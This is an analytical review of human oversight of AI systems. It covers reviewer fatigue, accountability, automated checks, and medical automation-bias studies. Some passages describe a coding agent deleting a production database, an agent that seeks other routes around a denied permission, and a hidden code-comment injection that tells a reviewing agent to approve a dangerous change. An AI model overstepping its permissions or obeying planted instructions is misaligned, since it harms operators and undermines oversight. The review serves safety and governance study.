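The same reasoning applies to any organisation that defends a tool by saying its staff often overrule it. Frequent overrides are evidence that the tool is poor, and Green would have the organisation improve it or stop using it. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not resolve every objection. If police use of facial recognition violates people's rights, correcting every false match does not make it acceptable, and may make it harder to oppose.

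Green's remedy is to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and rule out some uses altogether. If a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the arrangement on lay people first and then on the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's models include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

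It seems fair to ask for proof from the agency, which chose the system and controls the evidence about it. But the process would delay good tools along with bad ones, and officials working without an algorithm can also be inaccurate and prejudiced. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a company deciding whether its programmers may use a coding agent. The company could still adopt the main principle and require anyone who cites human review as a safeguard to show that the reviewers catch errors. Gaube and colleagues also want evidence that oversight works, but Green goes further and would presume that it doesn't until someone shows otherwise.

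### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for people in this position, who had little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, they absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation.

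Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But the operators had not designed the instruments, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, which workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

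Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. Her argument is about who gets blamed, so it could apply even where reviewers catch most errors. It also suggests that checks stay weak partly because an organisation that can blame its reviewer has less reason to improve the reviewer's instruments.

Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed the investigation, not the facial recognition. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the department's leaders had decided to use the system.

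Grigorev doesn't fit Elish's description well, because he set up the laptop, the agent and the backups himself. A junior programmer would fit it better if a manager chose the agent, set the deadline and told the programmer to approve its commands. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, proposes shifting legal liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. That would reduce the incentive to keep a reviewer just to take the blame, but it would not help the reviewer recognise a bad command.

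### Whether a weak check is better than none

These critics mostly claim that existing checks fail, which is easier to show than that no check could work. Bainbridge comes closest to the stronger claim. She thinks people cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than they can follow, and cannot watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says not to build the plant. But she recommends remedies for other cases, including regular practice, alarms, and computers that work at a pace the operator can follow.

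Green says it is an "open empirical question" how far oversight can improve, though he doubts that training and design can fully fix it. He mentions a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Mitchell and colleagues object to "current approaches" but propose many changes to human review, which suggests they don't think it is hopeless. Crootof and colleagues say good regulation is "hard" but "doable", and cite American railway rules that require designers to give operators adequate warning before the operators must act. They criticised the 2021 draft of the European AI Act because it did not make organisations that use AI train their overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act requires both, so the criticism no longer applies.

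A defender could also reply that even a poor reviewer catches some errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without any human involvement, accused people of fraud and, if they did not respond, started taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

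The reviewers did rather well if the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, which they may not have been. Out of 1,000 people the system accused, 70 would have committed fraud and 930 would not. If reviewers upheld all 70 correct accusations, and 44 per cent of the accusations they upheld were false, then they upheld about 55 false ones and rejected the other 875. They would have caught 94 per cent of the false accusations, but nearly half the people still accused would be innocent. A defender could fairly say that the reviewers spared hundreds of people, and Green could fairly answer that the agency should not have used a system that was wrong nine times out of ten.

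Critics mainly respond that a weak check can displace a stronger safeguard. Crootof and colleagues argue that putting a person in the loop distracts lawmakers from rules that would work better but are harder to write. American law sometimes rewards this substitution. Companies that make software to support doctors' decisions can avoid a costly regulatory process by designing the software to keep a human in the loop.

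Suppose a system would cause 100 harmful errors a year. Human review would catch 30 of them, and a better test before release would prevent 50. Using both would leave 35, if reviewers still caught 30% of the errors that remained after the test. The weak check is therefore worth adding to the test, but it does harm if the organisation skips the test because it has reviewers, since that leaves 70 errors instead of the 50 left by the test alone.

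The critics' legal examples and individual cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Article 14 will forbid the substitution for high-risk systems, on paper. Most companies that use coding agents will have no such rule. They can add an approval button and still let the agent delete the production database, although removing that permission would protect the database even when the reviewer makes a mistake.

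## The case for automated checks with a named human owner

Supporters of a third position want to automate most checks. Software would test or block each routine step, people would stop approving steps one by one, and a named person, the owner, would answer for the result. For example, removing an agent's permission to delete a database is a check that nobody has to remember to perform. Supporters share the critics' low opinion of approval clicks, but they mostly want to keep the AI system and replace the clicks.

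### Monperrus's argument against reviewing agents' code

In code review, a programmer reads and comments on a colleague's change before it joins the shared code. Software companies have relied on some form of it since an IBM engineer formalised code inspection in 1976. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that coding agents have made review unnecessary for most changes. He ran no new experiment but draws on earlier studies and agents' benchmark scores, so his argument depends on how well that evidence fits his conclusions.

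He claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people, and he names four: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. On defects, he cites research at Microsoft suggesting that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep logic errors. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, then fix a fault and rerun the tests. It can also explain a change to anyone who asks.

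His evidence is stronger for some of these purposes than for others. His main benchmark, SWE-bench, measures whether an agent can fix faults that users of open-source software have already reported. He says the best agents score above 80 per cent, but a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has reported. Monperrus also cites more relevant studies, in which models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people. He offers no separate argument about team awareness. He concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations in which programmers share unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for this.

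Monperrus next claims that having agents write code and people review it is a "dead end", because the review gives no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, which someone reading the changed lines will have trouble finding. Reviewers approve the code because it looks correct and the tests pass. But the study he cites for this dates from 2015, before coding agents existed, so it can show that ordinary code review was weak but not how people review an agent's work. The vendor's experiment in which only 13.6 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command is more direct evidence, although approving a command is a different task from reading code.

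He adds that human review cannot keep up. Suppose a team can review 50 changes a day, but its programmers, using agents, submit 60. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, which is four days of review work, and the reviewers are under pressure to read faster.

Finally, Monperrus argues that review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their time on it, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but people's time costs as much as before. But he doesn't estimate how many defects people would still catch or how much damage these would do. If a review costs $50 and people catch one fault that the agents missed in every 500 changes, review pays for itself only if that fault would have cost more than $25,000. Review might therefore be worth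 paying for on a payment system but not on a company's lunch menu.

Monperrus would therefore keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. An independent agent would review everything else and pass a change to a person if the agent was unsure or the change crossed a risk threshold. If 20 changes in 1,000 were high-risk and each took three minutes to check, the reviewer would need one hour to check those 20, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

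Someone has to sort the changes correctly, and an agent that misses a danger won't flag it. A fixed rule, such as sending every deletion of live data to a person, is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. But under that rule, Grigorev's agent would still have asked Grigorev, who let the command run. Fewer requests give people more time for each one, but they also need to see what the command will do.

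### Amazon's limits on what agents can do

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, made a similar case in an interview with The Register, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He said that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly start by doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

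Brandwine explains this by normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that returned safely, and had come to accept the damage. Brandwine's example is a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, grows used to false ones over the following weeks, and eventually misses a real emergency.

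The nurse is worn down by false alarms, whereas Vaughan described a whole organisation changing its idea of acceptable risk. Fewer alarms would help the nurse but not a company whose managers no longer ask whether its safeguards work. Willison quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who uses Vaughan's idea to warn that companies get used to trusting AI output and then "skip human oversight entirely" because nothing went wrong last time. A company that removed its approval step after a few months without incident, and didn't test what replaced it, would fit Rehberger's description.

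Amazon's alternative starts with permissions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and a narrower policy, generated for each task, reflects what the user wants done. Every agent also has its own identity, so investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The log records that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric", not that Eric did it. Under what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", whoever deployed an agent is responsible if a script it writes causes an outage, even if they never saw the script.

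Brandwine describes an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and fixates on deleting and recreating it, similar to what happened to Grigorev. Telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way. Brandwine gets much better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. But an explanation only makes the attempt less likely, so a restriction still has to block any remaining attempts, whatever route the agent takes. If Grigorev's agent had used an identity that could not delete anything in production, his approval would have done no harm. However, employees want agents with broad access, and The Next Web notes that none of Amazon's layers is foolproof.

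*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation by Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, that shows why long tasks need good checks. An agent that makes an error in 0.1 per cent of steps has about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (the exact figure is nearer 37). If a reviewer caught and corrected one error in seven, the chance would rise to about 42 per cent. An automated check that caught nine in ten would raise it to about 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated and that any uncorrected error means failure, although agents can sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes.

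### IBM on who should answer for an agent

The Next Web also reports that IBM has called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". IBM's charge that a reviewer's approval moves liability away from the company resembles Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

IBM's own publications say more about who should be accountable instead. *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* asks for human oversight and accountability across the whole life of a system, including decisions people make long before there is any output to approve. In *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, Boinodiris and Parker say that once people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", the accountable party is whoever signs off on using the agents and the automated systems that govern them.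 They still recommend human approval as a safety practice, alongside limits on what an agent can do, so IBM's position breaks less with human review than the phrase "liability laundering" suggests.

Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, also for IBM, lists questions a company should be able to answer about any transaction an agent carries out, including who authorised it, which people own the process, what the agent was set up to do, whether it did only that, and whether it lost its access afterwards. A company that cannot answer them may still have a named owner, but that owner could not explain what went wrong.

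### Where the critics would choose another remedy

Not all of the critics' objections to human review support automated checks. Green would first ask whether an agency should be using the algorithm at all. An automated check might catch many of the errors of a system like Michigan's, but it would not show whether the agency should be using it. Supporters of automated checks usually take the decision to deploy the agent as given and ask how to make it safe.

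Like Monperrus, Mitchell and colleagues would automate some checks, but their aim is to save reviewers' attention for the rest. Monperrus expects developers to move from reading lines of code to judging whole systems. Bainbridge's argument suggests that people who no longer read code may lose the knowledge they need for the difficult changes Monperrus reserves for them. Her remedy was regular practice, which would use some of the time that automated review saves.

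The proposal also suits some kinds of work better than others. A program runs the same whether a person or an agent approved a change to it, but someone refused a benefit may want a hearing, which neither an automated test nor an owner several levels up can easily give.

### The sellers' interest

Companies that sell agents have a reason to argue against human approval, because it slows their products down and limits how many a customer can use. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* lists among Amazon's products a developer agent, a security agent and an AI recruiter that interviews people with no human in the loop. In December 2026 Amazon also launched AWS Greenlight, which checks whether agents follow set rules. Garman told the launch audience that lack of trust was keeping customers from putting agents to work. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the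 Risk Managers*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, complains that AI companies "benefit twice" by selling both the systems and the means of overseeing them.

The Next Web presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon, but all four sell AI agents, so their agreement adds little independent support. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, though. Green and Bainbridge reached similar conclusions about human checks without selling anything to replace them. A vendor can also gain from keeping the approval step, because it can then blame the customer who approved the action. Amazon hasn't always acted as Brandwine's argument would suggest. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after a series of outages, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

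Buyers can test the automated check without settling the question of motive. They can give the check and their own reviewers work containing the same planted errors, compare the hit rates and false-alarm rates, and have someone other than the seller run the test.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A model that reviews its own code may miss its own mistakes. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may fail to flag the kinds of security flaws it tends to produce. Futurium makes the same point about oversight products, which often run on the model they are supposed to monitor, with different instructions, or on a closely related model.

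Monperrus proposes specialised models for security review. To reduce missed defects in general, he suggests several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, that must all agree before a change goes through. How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss different defects. Suppose each of three agents misses 10 per cent of defects. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one defect in 1,000. If 5 per cent of defects are of a kind that none of them can recognise, they will all miss at least 50 in 1,000, and a fourth agent of the same sort will barely change that. If each agent also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good changes, the three together will block about 14 per cent, and someone has to deal with those.

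Another reply is to use checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment. A permission limit works the same way regardless of the agent's reasoning. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which applies formal logic to prove whether something satisfies a written rule. The proof covers only what the rule says, so a rule against deleting anything labelled "production" would not protect a live database that somebody forgot to label. Ordinary tests have a similar weakness if the agent that wrote them misunderstood the task.

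Human reviewers can share an agent's blind spots too, as Grigorev did when he relied on the agent's own explanation. But people and models can also fail in different ways. Monperrus concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a code comment that tell a reviewing agent to approve a dangerous change, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. A person reading the comment would be unlikely to obey it, which is a good reason to keep a human reviewer for code that strangers submit, even when the change looks routine.

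An organisation can measure how far its coding agent's and checker's blind spots overlap by collecting faults the agent has introduced and testing how many the checker finds.

### An owner who sees nothing

A named owner, though more senior, could end up like the reviewer who signs without reading. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that naming one person may push the blame onto the nearest employee, who approved a system they did not design and had little power to stop. There is also room for disagreement about who the owner is. Brandwine holds the person who deployed the agent responsible, which could mean a junior engineer, while IBM's Boinodiris and Parker point to whoever approved the use of agents, more likely an executive. Amazon's critics have reason to care about the difference, since Last Week in AWS accused the company of blaming its engineers for an incident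 to protect a product.

Seniority doesn't guarantee control, though. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives and found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Seventy per cent of the executives said teams in their business deployed technology faster than the IT department could track it. IBM also reports 25 per cent fewer incidents at organisations that build controls into their AI systems. But IBM sells such controls, and companies that adopt them may be better run in other ways.

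There may also be no single person who controls enough to answer for everything. An essay on AIhub points out that in systems of several agents, no one actor controls every step that leads to harm. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, a manager sets the deadline and an engineer grants the permissions.

Supporters can reply that naming an owner does not excuse the model's provider or the company's managers. The owner's job is to make sure that somebody has chosen the limits, tested the checks and read the incident reports. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard proposal that would place liability on whoever "actually holds the leash", by analogy with medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves. A company following that principle would name as owner whoever can narrow an agent's permissions or switch it off, rather than whoever is named on the deployment request.

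The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer also apply to the named owner. The owner needs regular evidence of what the checks miss, such as results from planted errors and a random sample of the agent's work, but does not need to see every command. The owner also needs the power to act on that evidence, even when doing so is inconvenient. If someone would overrule an engineer for pausing an agent the week before a product launch, the company should name that person as the owner instead.

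## Can a reviewer tell when the AI is wrong?

A named owner can withdraw a failing system only after learning that it fails, and much of that information comes from the people who review its outputs. How reliable their rejections are depends on how often the system is wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent catches 16 of the errors, misses 4, and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 correct outputs. About three-quarters of her rejections are therefore mistakes, although she is quite good at the job. If the supplier makes the system more accurate and her hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, an even larger share of her rejections will be mistakes.

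| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 3% |

When two outputs in 1,000 are wrong, about 31 of every 32 outputs the reviewer rejects are correct. Colleagues who have to recheck them will complain, and she will probably learn to reject fewer. Signal detection theory can estimate the effect of this. In its simplest version, each output gives her some impression of being wrong, the impression is stronger on average for outputs that are wrong, and she rejects anything above a threshold. Her ability to tell the two kinds apart is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Hers is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5.

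If she raises her threshold until she wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of correct outputs, her hit rate falls to about 56 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it falls to about 27 per cent, so she misses most of the remaining errors. Her ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, *d′*, has not changed. She has only become more reluctant to object, which may be a sensible response to a better machine. Her attention may also suffer. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI models rarely make errors, and so miss the few that occur.

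Researchers need many AI errors to test whether people catch them, so the AI in most of the medical experiments is wrong between a sixth and a half of the time. A doctor using a more reliable tool at work may be less suspicious than the participants were, but she may also be more careful because a real patient depends on her answer.

### When doctors get wrong advice

Reviewers can become much less accurate when the AI's suggestion is wrong. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion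 was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment tested how people respond to advice that seems to come from a machine and provides little evidence about any real product.

Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure using a systematically biased AI model. Accuracy fell from 73 per cent without the model to 61.7 per cent with it, a figure that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* also gives. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be a failsafe against flawed AI.

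Both experiments used models that classify images. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference works. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

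Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The group given only sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group given flawed advice in half its cases averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the gap on the flawed cases alone would be about 28 points. The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

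The diagnosis researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of bad information. Someone who reads a textbook error will also make worse diagnoses, and nobody would call that a bias towards textbooks. The trial's design does not rule out their objection. It had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help that the second group never received. It also had no group that got the same wrong advice from a human colleague.

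In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whichever label it had. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, so it misled them even though they didn't especially trust machines.

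The Pakistani doctors did have contrary evidence available, as the usual definition of automation bias requires. They had the case itself and reference works. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration, says the researchers meant the errors to be ones a trained doctor could identify. Whether to call the result automation bias matters little to a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors, because the doctors in the trial missed errors either way, but it does affect the remedy. If people trust machines too much, reminding them that machines make mistakes might be enough. If any plausible bad information misleads them, a reminder won't help much, and they need another source to check the information against.

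### Whether the pair beats the better partner

AI tools give good advice as well as wrong advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

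The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what an organisation means by human review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

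*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update to the 2024 analysis by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. It again found that people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The 2024 analysis had given some reason to think this loss was disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

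AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent checked more. The comparison with AI alone also rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured how the AI did by itself. The studies vary so much that the average can't predict the result in any particular workplace. Still, two analyses of largely separate evidence found the same pattern.

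Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will probably make care worse. They cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone, and research showing that people, especially experts, often override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

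Average performance is an incomplete measure of an overseer's value, however. The reviewer in the invented example lowers accuracy from 98 to 94.7 per cent, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis even if the 16 errors she caught mattered far more than the 49 correct outputs she rejected. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combine don't weight mistakes by their consequences.

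They do support the critics' warning that a reviewer can make a good system worse, so a hospital should also count the correct outputs that its reviewers change.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Using the AI may also make reviewers worse at the task, as Bainbridge predicted for people who supervise automatic plants. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove growths that could turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced such a tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

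If the AI caused this drop, using it made doctors miss things they would once have found, but the study was observational and does not establish the cause. Researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, and the patients, the workload or the choice of who was examined without it could have changed between the two periods. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured. The headline of eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* nonetheless presents the AI as the cause, and the JAMA essay treats the loss of skill as already documented.

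Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, in which case they might recover quickly once they noticed. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then have all of them examine patients without it, and test them again after a period of practice. Until someone does this, the Polish figures are a good reason for hospitals to monitor how their doctors perform without AI, but they don't show how much skill the doctors lost by using it.

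### What explanations do

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answer so that a reviewer can find flaws in its reasoning. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

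AI raised the public's accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent overall, and written explanations produced the largest gain. But they did so by making people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right:

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
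| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the bare answer, a written explanation raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is wrong less than about 42 per cent of the time, so a designer who looked only at the average would add them to almost any usable product. But they also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Participants would have been right 83 per cent of the time if they had simply copied the AI's answers, compared with the 76 per cent they achieved when they also used their own judgement.

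Doctors in a second experiment seemed much more resistant to wrong AI advice. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin condition in a photograph, and wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught". But these doctors named the right condition only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI. Wrong advice could hardly lower such a low score, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another wouldn't change it. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. But because the doctors were seldom right on their own, the experiment can't show that they would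 keep a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicts it.

Radiologists were most accurate when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning for its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only the diagnosis.

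Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors, but their figures for the wrong diagnoses support this less than the overall scores do. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw only the diagnosis. Part of the overall advantage arose because the AI was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 80 per cent of cases right rather than 75 per cent. The benefit remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which every version of the AI was equally right or wrong.

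The harm from the ranked list far outweighed the benefit of the reasoning. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five can seem complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. This is disconcerting because doctors are trained to list alternatives to avoid settling on one answer too early. However, the AI was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, so a few unusual ones could have influenced these rates.

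Other evidence suggests that explanations do little to help reviewers catch errors. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians with the biased model were right 63.9 per cent of the time when they saw explanations and 61.7 per cent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. Their update found that people improved more over working alone when the AI provided explanations, but the same result would appear if explanations mostly persuaded people to follow an AI that is usually right.

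### Judging first

If an explanation persuades people because they read it before forming a view, asking them to record their own view first might help, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for users of agents. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Half their participants diagnosed each image alone and then saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered the case with it hidden. Final overall accuracy was about the same in either order, both for the public and for doctors. But when the AI's answer came first, a larger share of people were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among doctors who read written explanations, that share was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues also report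 that people who saw the AI's answer first did worse on the cases it got wrong.

They call this "clear evidence" for asking the human first, which seems too strong because overall accuracy did not change. Judging first may also lead doctors to ignore good advice along with bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little when they came later.

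When to show the doctor the AI's suggestion depends on the clinic's aim. If the clinic wants the most correct diagnoses and the AI is good, showing the suggestion early may be better. If it wants the doctor to act as a check, it should ask for her judgement first. This also leaves a record of her first answer, so the clinic can count how often she dropped a right diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer and how often she corrected a wrong one. If she sees only the AI's answer and signs it, nobody can tell whether she agreed with it or just deferred to it.

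### Displayed confidence and nudges

An AI system can also display its confidence in each answer, so that reviewers know which ones to check more closely. In the 2024 analysis, displaying confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This may be because a model that misreads a case often still reports high confidence, which discourages the reviewer from checking the wrong answer.

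Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested an outside rating in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They again gave doctors six cases with AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of them. All 72 doctors had some training in AI. Half saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a number, which showed the average rating that three language models from different families had given the recommendation. The researchers call this a nudge because it steers the doctor's attention without taking away any choice.

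Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The trial tested the accuracy note and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects, but the light seems more likely to have helped because only the light showed doctors which cases to doubt.

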